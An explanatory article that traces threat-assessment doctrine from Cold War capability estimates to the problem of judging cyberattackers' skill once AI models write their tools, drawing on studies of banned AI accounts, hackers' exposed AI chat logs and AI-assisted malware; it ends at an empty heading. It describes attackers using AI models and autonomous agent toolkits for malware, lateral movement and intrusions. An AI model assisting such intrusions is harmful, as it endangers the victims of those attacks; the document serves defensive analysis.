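# Assessing adversary capability when tools no longer reflect skill

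## What a threat assessment estimates, and why tools came to stand for skill

Threat assessment is the branch of intelligence work that estimates who might do harm, what they could do, and how likely they are to try. Armies, spy agencies, police forces and company security teams use it mainly to decide where to spend money on defence. Lin (2012), in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, divides the job into estimating the damage that would follow if an adversary exploited a weakness, whether particular adversaries can exploit it, and whether they will.

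Adversary capability is an attacker's ability to carry out an attack. In computer security, analysts have often judged it by the attacker's software. Good attack software took skilled people, time and money to make, so an attacker who used it presumably had all three. AI models have undermined that reasoning, because they write competent software for people who could not have written it themselves. Governments and AI companies face a similar problem outside computing when they try to work out whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon.

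The concepts that analysts bring to these questions are much older than the technology. Most of them date from the early Cold War.

### Capability times intent

The best-known statement of the doctrine comes from J. David Singer, an American political scientist, in a 1958 article on disarmament:

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Intent here means an actor's will to cause a particular harm. The words "perceived" and "estimated" show that the formula describes what an observer believes, and the observer can be wrong about either factor. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces a common defence adage back to this article and explains Singer's purpose. If threat is a product, governments can bring it to zero by removing either factor, and Singer proposed to address capability by moving weapons into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes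 that the Cold War threat ended through the loss of intent instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

Singer described what agencies were already doing. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, Vandepeer (2011) found capability and intention paired in a 1936 American book on combat intelligence, in British intelligence papers of 1947, and in a 1950 US estimate titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. American and Australian law define foreign intelligence partly by the same two words, while the British statutes refer to "actions or intentions" and leave capability out. Analysts use the two factors as headings under which they sort what they know; Vandepeer does not suggest that they multiply numbers.

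Multiplying capability by intent has consequences even for an analyst who never assigns numbers. Vandepeer quotes the political scientist Richard Betts on the most obvious one: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero." Betts's example is that France and Britain could incinerate dozens of American cities, but nobody in Washington worries about it. Övet (2020) repeats the example in *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*.

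Multiplying intent by capability has a less obvious consequence that matters more for AI. If intent stays at I and capability grows by ΔC, the threat grows by I × ΔC. A new, easily obtained means of attack therefore adds nothing to the threat from people who have no wish to use it, but adds a great deal to the threat from people who always wanted to do harm and never knew how. If a technology mainly helps the unskilled, the actors to worry about are those who used to pose little threat only because they lacked capability.

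Singer's formula is useful for showing that a threat requires both factors, but it shouldn't be used for more than that. Neither factor has a natural unit, and "twice as much intent" has no clear meaning. Some writers add the two factors instead of multiplying them, which leaves a threat even when one of them is absent.

### What an actor can do, and against whom

Singer's article is a poor guide to what "capability" means. A better one is the January 1956 issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, published two years earlier and devoted to the word. Its editors remarked that nearly everyone in the agency was "in the capabilities business" at one time or another. The lead essay was Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*.

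Smith, following military doctrine, defined a capability as a course of action that is within an actor's power and that would, if carried out, affect the interests of whoever is asking. An intelligence officer may know the enemy's weapons, supplies, training and morale in detail, but in Smith's account this knowledge is "still not a statement of enemy capabilities." The officer must also work out what the enemy could do with those resources in combination, given the terrain and weather. Smith also complained of estimates that used "capabilities" to mean "resources" or "chances".

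Smith then distinguishes gross capability, which is what an actor could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which is what it could do against the opposition it would actually meet. One of Smith's examples of a gross statement is that Communist China could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina, which leaves open whether another power might make that impossible. A net statement specifies the opposition, for example that China could take the island of Quemoy if only Nationalist Chinese forces defended it. Many real statements can be read either way. An estimate that Soviet forces were capable of "overrunning continental Europe" might have meant that they could beat the West's armies, or only that they had enough men and trucks to drive to the Atlantic.

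The distinction also applies to computers. A group that can break into mail servers running old software has a gross capability. Whether it can break into one bank's mail server, which the bank updates every week and watches at night, depends on its net capability, which can change even if the group does nothing. According to Smith, an actor's gross capability changes only when its own strength, resources or skills change, while its net capability also changes with the other side's.

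Net estimates need knowledge of one's own defences, but Smith reports that American intelligence officers were under orders not to judge their own side's plans. As a result, no national estimate set out how a Soviet invasion of Europe would fare against the forces in its way, and policy-makers who needed the answer made it up "off the cuff". Lin describes a related distortion in assessments of cyberattack. Analysts know little about the adversary, so they credit it with every weapon it might have and assume that it makes no mistakes. They know their own side well, so they assume that the defence performs at its average. On these assumptions, an adversary who is evenly matched with the defender will always appear to win.

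Smith also insists on separating what an actor can do from what it will do. Predicting what a nation will do takes "divination, and luck", while setting out what it can do is closer to a trade that one person can teach another. An estimate need not list everything possible. Britain could have conquered Iceland in 1956, but no American estimate mentioned it. Smith allows analysts to drop a capability when using it would serve none of the actor's objectives, would run against its political or moral compulsions, or would bring losses that are too great. But these are judgments of probability, and Smith had seen them go wrong. Few people would have guessed beforehand that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, was psychologically capable of breaking with Stalin. Smith advises analysts to count all the things an actor is physically able to do as capabilities, "rejecting many as improbable but none as impossible."

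### Groups without armies

Singer and Smith were both writing about states. Satellites can photograph a state's tanks and missiles, and its leaders give speeches. Övet compares Cold War assessment to a jigsaw puzzle in which analysts counted the other army's tanks, rockets and soldiers, added the head of state's announcements, and looked for the missing pieces. Analysts often took hostile intent for granted, so they skipped the speeches and calculated the threat from military capacity alone.

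Vandepeer's main argument is that this approach is too simple for groups whose members and boundaries nobody can define, and the thesis tests it on three attacks. In September 2001, nineteen men with links to al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States using hijacked airliners, which no list of the group's weapons would have included. In October 2002, members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network in Southeast Asia, killed 202 people in Bali. In July 2005, four British citizens with home-made bombs carried out the largest attack on London since the Second World War, and years later investigators still could not confirm the men's exact connection with al-Qaeda. The formula is hardest to apply to the London attack, because an analyst estimating the bombers' capability would first have had to know that these four men were a group with a plan, and there was very little equipment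 to count.

Several writers have tried to fix the formula by adding factors. Övet collects versions that multiply capability and intent by the target's vulnerability or the attacker's opportunity. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) multiplies them by "authority" to attack a given target in a given way, on the grounds that an armed group's culture and supporters limit what it may do. Övet reasonably asks how many factors would be enough, and keeps capability and intent as the main ones.

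That conclusion seems right. Vulnerability, for instance, is largely what Smith calls net capability. The critics' stronger point is that capability is hard to measure in a small and secret actor, because the familiar signs are missing and an analyst has to rely on substitutes.

### From the tool to the people behind it

This difficulty is greater with attackers on computer networks. Lin reviews the standard methods for assessing an armed force and finds that none of them works for these attackers. Software can be copied at no cost, so counting an adversary's programs is meaningless. An engineer can guess a foreign tank's top speed from experience with tanks at home, but has to take a program apart to learn what it does. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, and only someone who read its code could have known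 that a faulty random number generator had slowed it down considerably.

Counting people, such as the computer science graduates in a foreign army, works no better, because the force of a cyberattack depends far more on how good the best operators are than on how many operators there are. Lin adds that analysts who look only at an adversary's capabilities, by which Lin chiefly means its weapons, leave out operational skill, or how well the adversary uses them. Good information about that skill is scarce.

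After a break-in, investigators have the software the intruder left behind and records of what it did, so they came to judge the intruder's skill by the software. To make a serious tool work, someone has to find a flaw in the target's systems, write code that exploits it reliably, test that code on the versions the target runs, and keep it hidden from security products. Each step takes the time of scarce, expensive specialists. Few organisations can employ them, so a tool that shows their work is evidence of such an organisation.

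Ben Buchanan gives the most careful version of this reasoning in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*. It borrows a framework from David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which grades an operation on six components:

- where the tools come from
- how the operators use them
- how the tools communicate over the network
- how much testing went into them
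- how well they persist on a machine
- operational security, the care an actor takes not to expose itself

Persistence is one example. Ordinary malicious software installs itself like any other program, and the owner can remove it by reinstalling the operating system. Code hidden in firmware, the built-in software that runs a hard drive or starts up the computer, survives a reinstall but takes far more resources to develop.

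A group that the security firm Kaspersky named Equation studied the designs of hard drives from twelve leading manufacturers and wrote code that was stored in their firmware. Buchanan judges it quite likely that Equation was part of the NSA, and connects the quality of its tools with the billions of dollars and many years that the agency had invested. The operators of another toolkit, Project Sauron, changed their methods and infrastructure for every target, and went at least five years without public detection. In cases like these, the inference from tool to actor looks sound, because the work was beyond a lone amateur.

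The quality of a tool is evidence about whoever made it. It is evidence about the intruder only if the intruder made the tool or belongs to the organisation that paid the maker. That was a safe assumption for hard-drive firmware that nobody else had, but it was often false in other cases.

### Three ways of writing capability down

Analysts record what they find in shared frameworks, and some of these have the step from tool to actor built in.

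*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) keeps tools separate from the adversary who uses them, even though it calls the tools "capability". It describes every intrusion event by four features at the corners of a diamond: an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. "Capability" means the tools or techniques used in the event, from guessing passwords by hand to elaborate automation, and an adversary's complete set of them is its "arsenal". Smith would have called these resources. Each feature has its own confidence value, so an analyst can be sure about the tool and unsure about the adversary. Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it, and note that one well-funded customer may direct several operators with different tools. In their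 list of the external resources an event needs, they put Metasploit, a free kit for testing and attacking systems, under software, and knowing how to run it under knowledge. Of these distinctions, the one between having a tool and being able to use it matters most for AI.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that Dataminr's *The Importance of the Diamond Model for Cyber Threat Intelligence* also dates to 2013. Analysts use its numbered entries, called techniques, to describe what an intruder did, such as sending a deceptive email or stealing stored passwords. The entries don't rate the intruder's skill, though the catalogue does list developing tools separately from obtaining them from others. An analyst can still misuse the catalogue by treating a long list of techniques as a mark of skill.

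STIX, a standard format that organisations use to exchange threat intelligence, includes a scale of attacker sophistication with seven grades of skill. *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication* reproduces the scale from STIX version 2.0.

| Grade | What the actor does with tools |
|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts that are easy to find |
| Intermediate | Uses attack frameworks and toolkits proficiently |
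| Advanced | Develops its own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities |
| Expert | Works on discovering and using unknown malicious code |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded team that finds new vulnerabilities and builds exploits for them |
| Strategic | As a state, plants vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or supply |

The lower three grades describe people who use tools that others have made, and the grades from "advanced" upwards describe people who make their own. An earlier version of the scale, in the STIX Project's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, made the same distinction and described an innovator as someone able to write "unique programs". The scale formally grades people, not software, but in practice an analyst who finds a custom tool in a victim's network can readily grade the actor "advanced", because that grade describes people who make such tools.

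STIX rates resources on a separate scale from skill because, as its notes on the skill scale point out, a brilliant attacker may have few resources and a clumsy one might have the backing of a crime ring. In the current standard (OASIS Open, 2025), the resource scale runs from a lone individual to a government. The skill scale has no grade for someone who holds a custom tool but doesn't understand it. By the wording of the grades, a novice whose AI model has written a new program is at "none" for running a tool without understanding it, and arguably at "advanced" for having had it developed.

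### The inference was weak before AI

Long before AI models could write good tools, people who could not build them were getting them in at least three ways.

Penetration-testing kits were the most ordinary shared tools. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers use kits such as Metasploit and the commercial product Cobalt Strike, which let a trained person run exploits and control machines remotely from a menu. Criminals used the same kits, often in pirated copies, and so did state intelligence services. A competent intrusion with Cobalt Strike might therefore come from a tester, a criminal or an intelligence service.

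Leaks made much better tools public. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files of hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and demanded a ransom. It spread using an exploit that the NSA had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the month before. The rest of the worm was poorly made. It checked for a web address that nobody owned, and a researcher halted the outbreak by registering that address. The operators also had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. RAND lists WannaCry with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, among incidents that experts linked to capable actors, and North Korea's hackers were certainly very capable. But the exploit that made WannaCry dangerous reflected the NSA's skill.

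A few weeks later another attack disabled the shipping company Maersk. Rafal Rohozinski, testifying to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), connected it with the Shadow Brokers leak and called it "repackaged code that was effectively employed." Rohozinski considered Russia's technical sophistication ordinary, but was impressed by the tradecraft and process it had developed around the use of such code. On that view, an analyst who judged the attackers by their exploit would have assessed the skill of the people who wrote it and missed the attackers' skill in using it.

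The third route was purchase. Firms such as the Israeli company NSO Group sold governments spyware that could take over a phone without its owner touching anything. Some of the buyers were police and security services that could never have developed it. An analyst who found the spyware could infer that the operator was a government with a budget and a willing vendor, but could infer almost nothing about the technical skill of its staff.

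Plain tools don't show that an attacker lacks skill either, since skilled attackers have reasons to use them. Buchanan calls this the conservation of sophistication. Public tools are cheap and save on training. They also give investigators fewer clues, because thousands of people use them. An actor that doesn't reuse its own rare code loses less when a victim discovers one operation. Equation's operators seem to have used their hard-drive code only about five times. Anyone who encountered them in a routine operation would have seen ordinary tools, and Buchanan warns analysts against concluding from public tools that an actor lacks sophistication.

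The word "sophisticated" had also become nearly worthless as evidence of an attacker's skill. In 2015 the British telecoms company TalkTalk called one of several intrusions it suffered that year "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating the breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old, and at least one of the breaches used an old, easily blocked attack on databases. Buchanan explains that a company disclosing a breach would rather have lost to an expert than to a schoolboy, and that this also makes its insurance claim look better. Security firms get attention for discovering formidable enemies. Journalists rarely see the forensic data that would let them check such claims, as Buchanan adds in The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations*.

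Scholars of attribution, the work of establishing who is behind an attack, had reached a similar view. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, argued that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. In a talk at Swiss Cyber Storm (2017), Guitton listed sophistication among the misleading criteria for state sponsorship, along with the scale of the attack and who benefits from it. The criterion stayed in use. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, on the 2016 theft of documents from the US Democratic National Committee, says the sophistication of the attacks suggested a foreign intelligence service rather than ordinary activists. The conclusion was correct, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. But according to the prosecutors, those officers had relied heavily on deceptive emails, which anyone can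 send.

Carelessness is also an unreliable sign of low skill. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) reports that some sloppy operators work for states and believe that nobody will punish them.

Inferring skill from tools was most reliable when nobody had seen the code before. Leaked exploits and commercial kits turn up in many unrelated intrusions, so analysts learned to recognise them and give them little weight. Unseen code had been written for the purpose, probably by someone who worked for or with the people using it.

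### What AI adds

AI models weaken the inference that unique code has a developer behind it, because they can produce such code without one. Leaked tools and kits are the same for everyone who gets them, whereas a model writes a new tool for each person who asks, tailors it to their target and revises it when it fails.

AI models also help people use the tools they already have. Metasploit was free for many years before AI, but most people couldn't do much with it because they didn't know which part to choose or what an error message meant. A model can explain the error and suggest the next step. Of the resources listed in the Diamond Model, it supplies the software and much of the knowledge. Leaks and kits supplied little of that knowledge, and spyware vendors supplied it only to customers who could pay.

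An assessment therefore has to separate some quantities that analysts could once treat as one. Tool quality is how well made and advanced the software is. Operator skill is what the people behind an operation can do without a model's help. AI-assisted capability is what they can do with the models and software actually available to them, given the safeguards they face. Of these, AI-assisted capability is closest to what Smith meant by a capability, because it describes courses of action open to a real actor in real conditions.

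The gain that a model brings is called uplift: an actor's performance with the model, compared with the same actor's performance without it. In its simplest form,

Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

In an invented example, novices complete a task 5% of the time on their own and 35% with a model, while experts go from 80% to 85%. The uplift is 30 percentage points for the novices and 5 for the experts, but each expert is still far more dangerous than each novice. Uplift measures only the improvement, so an actor who gains a lot may still lack the capability an attack requires. Whether the novices pose more danger in total depends on how many there are and, going back to Singer, on how many want to do harm.

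Smith's distinction between gross and net capability applies to this number too, because an experiment with no active defender measures a gain in gross capability. Defenders also have AI models. If both sides grow stronger in the same proportion, by Smith's reasoning each side's gross capability rises while its net capability stays the same.

Uplift also depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out many steps in sequence. Someone using only a chat window has to copy out the model's code, run it, and report the result. With scaffolding, the model runs the code itself, reads the result, and tries again. Two actors with the same model and the same skill can therefore have widely different capabilities, so an estimate of uplift is incomplete unless it states which scaffolding the actor had.

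## How much an attacker's tools still reveal

An advanced tool is evidence of skill only if skilled attackers are more likely than unskilled ones to have it. Analysts can express the strength of that evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a skilled attacker has the tool divided by the probability that an unskilled attacker has it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 attackers are skilled. Of the skilled attackers, 60% have an advanced tool. At first only 2% of the unskilled attackers have one, perhaps bought or copied from a leak. After AI models spread, 30% of them do.

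| | 2% of the unskilled have the tool | 30% of the unskilled have the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers with the tool | 60 | 60 |
| Unskilled attackers with the tool | 18 | 270 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60% ÷ 2% = 30 | 60% ÷ 30% = 2 |
| Chance that an attacker with the tool is skilled | 60 ÷ 78 = 77% | 60 ÷ 330 = 18% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a head count:

Odds of skill after finding the tool = odds before × likelihood ratio

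The odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 30 gives 30 to 9, a probability of 77%, while multiplying them by 2 gives only 2 to 9, or 18%.

The skilled attackers in this example are as well equipped as before. The tool loses its value as evidence of skill because unskilled attackers outnumber them nine to one, so even a small percentage of the unskilled is a large group. Once about 7% of the unskilled have the tool, an attacker who has it is as likely to be unskilled as skilled. If AI also gave the tool to every skilled attacker while 30% of the unskilled still had it, an attacker with the tool would have only a 27% chance of being skilled.

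A likelihood ratio of 2 is still some evidence of skill, but the resulting probability depends heavily on the starting odds. If half the intruders in some kind of network are skilled, perhaps because it holds little that amateurs want, finding the same tool raises the probability of skill from 50% to 67%. As tools become weaker evidence, analysts need a better idea of who attacks such targets.

For real attackers, both percentages are unknown. Several studies published in 2026 bear on them, though none set out to measure them.

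### A year of banned accounts

The largest of these studies comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts for such activity that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to analyse.

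For each account, the team summarised what the user had done with Claude, extracted the attacker behaviour from the summary, and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, the broader aims that techniques serve, such as scouting a target or stealing data. The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, combining points for the actor, the model's contribution and the impact. The score partly reflected the actor's technical sophistication, which Claude graded from the account's prompts and use of tools.

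The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues remark that five years earlier, such breadth might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. Such breadth no longer separates skilled actors from unskilled ones. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, puts the average at about 16 techniques for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled.

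Skill was also a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade from the risk score, so that it would not be correlated with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The number of techniques correlated with the risk score at r = 0.27. On this scale, 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score is 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% (0.28²) of the variance in the rest of the score, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Predicting each account's score from its skill grade would typically give errors only 4% smaller than guessing the average every time. If both quantities followed bell curves, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts would have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

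The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, so that request did little to distinguish them. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of risk. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

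Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, but the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Use of Claude for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers, including some of low and middling skill, were starting to use the model inside networks as well as to prepare attacks. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

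### How far to trust the correlations

The skill grade is the weakest part of the study. Claude based it partly on whether an account's tools were custom-made or off the shelf, counting custom tools as a sign of skill. The study therefore can't test whether custom tools reveal skill.

Errors in the skill grades would also make the correlation look smaller than it is. If half the variation in the grades were random error, a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.28. But even a correlation of 0.40 means skill accounts for only 16% of the variance in the risk score, so skill would probably still be a weak predictor after correcting for the error.

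All 832 accounts belonged to Anthropic customers who got caught. An operator who spreads requests over several providers, or runs an open model on a private computer, is less likely to be among them. This selection could also make skill and risk look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. An unskilled user may come to a provider's attention mainly by asking for something alarming, while a skilled user may attract attention through technically advanced work, whatever its purpose.

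The risk score also measures concern. In a note on the method, Guru and colleagues say they wanted it to flag both an inexperienced user who makes a working exploit by accident and a malware author with no known victim. They say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Skill could therefore still matter a great deal to an attack's outcome, even with a correlation of 0.28 with the risk score.

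The study claims more than its data support when it calls skill a weak predictor of uplift. Anthropic had no record of these people working without Claude, so it could not measure uplift.

The finding on technique counts holds up better, but it covers only the techniques for which people used Claude, while an investigator at a victim's office sees what the intruder did with or without it. A skilled intruder may do half the work unaided, so the real gap between skilled and unskilled could be wider than 20 techniques to 16. The lower figure matters more, though, because unskilled people were getting help with 16 kinds of attacker behaviour, many of which they presumably could not have managed alone.

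Verizon's 2026 breach report used 11 months of the same data as Anthropic, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to theCUBE Research, the report found that fewer than 2.5% of observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. If that holds among attackers generally, a tool built on a rare technique is still fairly good evidence of skill, because few people were getting such tools from a model.

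That may not last. As CGTN (2026) reported, Verizon warned that rapid progress in AI might make its assessment obsolete, and its data did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Guru and colleagues describe that model as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Once attackers can use such models, a rare technique will be much weaker evidence of an attacker's skill.

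### What hackers' own logs show

AI coding tools leave records of prompts on the machines where people use them, and some hackers have accidentally exposed those records online. Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, collected such records and published an analysis in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among the tools involved. Talos wrote that an actor's skill "largely determines" how effectively the actor can use AI and how much impact that use has, which appears to be the opposite of Anthropic's conclusion.

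In one of its cases, a person with little understanding of programming wanted software for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and a model wrote the basic tool. When the tool didn't work properly, the person could only ask the model to fix it, and the model increasingly refused.

The operator of a bulk email business got further. Talos rated this person intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but only novice to intermediate as a developer. The model built and ran a large platform on instructions as short as "u do it". The platform's messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail began to restrict them. The model spent much of its time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused.

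A French-speaking credential thief used a model to turn published security research into a system for breaking into web servers and collecting passwords and keys. The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files contain information from 54 targets. Talos rated this actor, too, as better at running operations than at developing software. Some of the system's features did not work as advertised, but enough did to make it usable.

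The most capable actors built platforms that needed very little human attention. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and could go from scouting a target to keeping a foothold without human action. Its operators compromised a series of victims, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Talos rates operating and development skill separately, which makes the cases much more useful. The mail operator and the credential thief both had software well beyond what they could have written. An analyst who judged them by the code would have overrated them as developers, but might have judged them fairly as operators from how they ran it.

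"Largely determines" is still a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Talos describes a handful of cases and doesn't count how many skilled and unskilled actors succeeded. Everyone in the collection had been careless enough to expose their logs, so hackers with good operational security are probably missing. Talos also judged skill and results from the same records, so actors whose projects worked will tend to look more skilled than those whose projects failed.

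Anthropic's and Talos's findings appear to conflict mostly because the companies measured different outcomes. If a novice asks Claude for help moving through a hospital's network, the request counts towards a high risk score even if the attempt fails. Talos looked at whether such people succeeded, and often they didn't. Skill can have little effect on what people attempt but a large effect on what they achieve. The companies do disagree about how skill affects the benefit from AI, but neither had a comparison with attackers working without AI, which would settle the question.

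### From samples to victims

Investigators usually can't see prompts, but they often have a file from a victim's computer. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searched for them in records from customers' computers. It found only 12, or 3%, and the company's products detected and blocked them. Most of the other samples were demonstrations by researchers, tests of security products, or ordinary malware using the name of a popular AI product as bait.

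Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several research teams believe was written partly with AI. All seven dated from the same six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes that pace as a sign of a language model, though it might once have suggested a team of developers.

Unit 42 concludes that creating malware and getting it to work against a defended network are different problems, and that AI has not solved the second for malware authors. This is Smith's distinction between gross and net capability. An analyst can learn very little about an author from a good program in a public collection of samples, but can learn more from finding the same program working on a well-defended network, because someone had to get it there and keep it running, or had a model that could.

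The figure of 12 in 405 is not the share of AI-written malware that succeeds, because many of the 405 samples were never meant for an attack. The endpoint records cover only Palo Alto Networks' customers and stop in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files, so it could not have found a new program that a model wrote for a single attacker.

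Analysts also cannot reliably tell which files belong on a list of "AI malware". Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* points out that most of the benefits attackers get from generative AI cannot be determined from the finished malware. Such a list therefore over-represents authors who left obvious traces, such as a model's name in the file name.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, collected its own samples of AI-assisted malware and could link only 1.4% of them to known targeted attacks, which fits Unit 42's account. But antivirus programs that recognise known code missed 39% of the samples when Arctic Wolf collected them. This doesn't contradict Unit 42's claim that existing products catch AI-written malware, because that claim is based largely on products that monitor what a program does.

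The 39% figure also makes unfamiliar code a weaker sign of a capable developer, because Arctic Wolf's collection contains a lot of such code with hardly any connection to serious operations.

Often there is no malware to judge. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. Many intruders now use valid passwords and the victim's own administrative software. These cases have little to do with AI-written code, but they further reduce how often analysts can settle an assessment by looking at the quality of an attacker's tools.

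### Who gains most from AI

Who an analyst can still rule out after finding an advanced tool depends on whether AI mainly helps beginners, middling groups or experts. If it helps beginners little, the analyst can at least discount them.

A common view is that mid-level groups gain the most from language models. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a good case for this. Mid-level groups know enough to check a model's output and apply it, but previously lacked the resources to work quickly and at scale. Beginners can't recognise the model's mistakes, and elite state groups can already do most of what it offers. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, built a language model into malware in 2025, and CrowdStrike found the result no more effective than traditional malware.

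CSIS takes its central claim from CrowdStrike, which says that moderately resourced actors "highly likely benefit the most" from AI and names the ransomware group Punk Spider as an example. CrowdStrike shows no data for this. Its claim is also about resources, not skill, and the same report lists Punk Spider among the sophisticated ransomware groups. The separate STIX scales for skill and resources allow for a group that is highly skilled but short of staff, and a model that writes scripts helps such a group a great deal. Read this way, CrowdStrike's claim fits with Talos's finding that skilled people get more out of AI. CSIS's term "mid-tier" blurs the distinction between skill and resources, and it also covers North Korea, whose hackers are more than moderately skilled.

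CrowdStrike has since shifted its emphasis. In its August 2026 report, according to Cyber Daily, the company said AI was lowering the bar for less-skilled attackers and letting them operate at a higher relative skill level.

There is better data on ordinary users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Novices achieved verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or better did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without writing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

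That study defined expertise as understanding the task, which need not include being able to program. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and people in other occupations in about 26%. Talos's credential thief, who understood intrusions better than software, fits this pattern. Intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, which also lends some support to the mid-level view. But a model graded the expertise here too, the users were mostly doing ordinary work, and success rates don't measure how much the model helped, since an expert who succeeded with it might well have succeeded alone.

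Results from one competition suggest instead that AI helps the most skilled teams most. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, held a three-day competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's analysis covered 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but nobody assigned teams to the two groups at random, so the elite teams that used AI agents may have differed from other elite teams in other ways.

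The ranking also depends on how one measures a gain. Using multiples favors people who were already productive. An elite team that goes from ten solved challenges to forty has quadrupled its output, while a beginner who goes from none to one has no multiple to report. But the beginner has gained the ability to carry out an attack, and in threat assessment that can matter more than extra speed for someone who was already dangerous.

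Estimates from risk modelling don't settle the question either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combined judgments from human experts and from language models simulating experts. The estimated increase in risk was largest in a phishing scenario with the least capable class of attacker, but the scenarios as a whole showed no clear, strong correlation between an attacker's capability and the increase.

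Much of the disagreement may be due to timing. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and focused on lower-skilled attackers. Its results supported the sceptics. According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants struggled even with AI, and any gain was too small to distinguish from chance. But the same paper reports that by April 2026, AI capabilities had made offensive cyber much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

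The usual argument is that beginners gain little because they can't spot a model's errors. That was a good reason when a person had to run the code and work out what had gone wrong, but it is weaker when an agent tests its own code and tries again. The view that mid-level attackers gain the most was probably a fair description of 2025, but it looks less convincing with each generation of agents.

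As long as beginners gain little from AI, an advanced tool is unlikely to be a beginner's, but it no longer helps an analyst tell a middling group from an elite one. If agents help real attackers as much as they did in RAND's later work, the analyst won't be able to rule out beginners either. An analyst who estimated in 2025 that 2% of unskilled attackers could get such a tool should have revised that number by the end of 2026.

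## Stating the question: which actor, which harm, which target, by when

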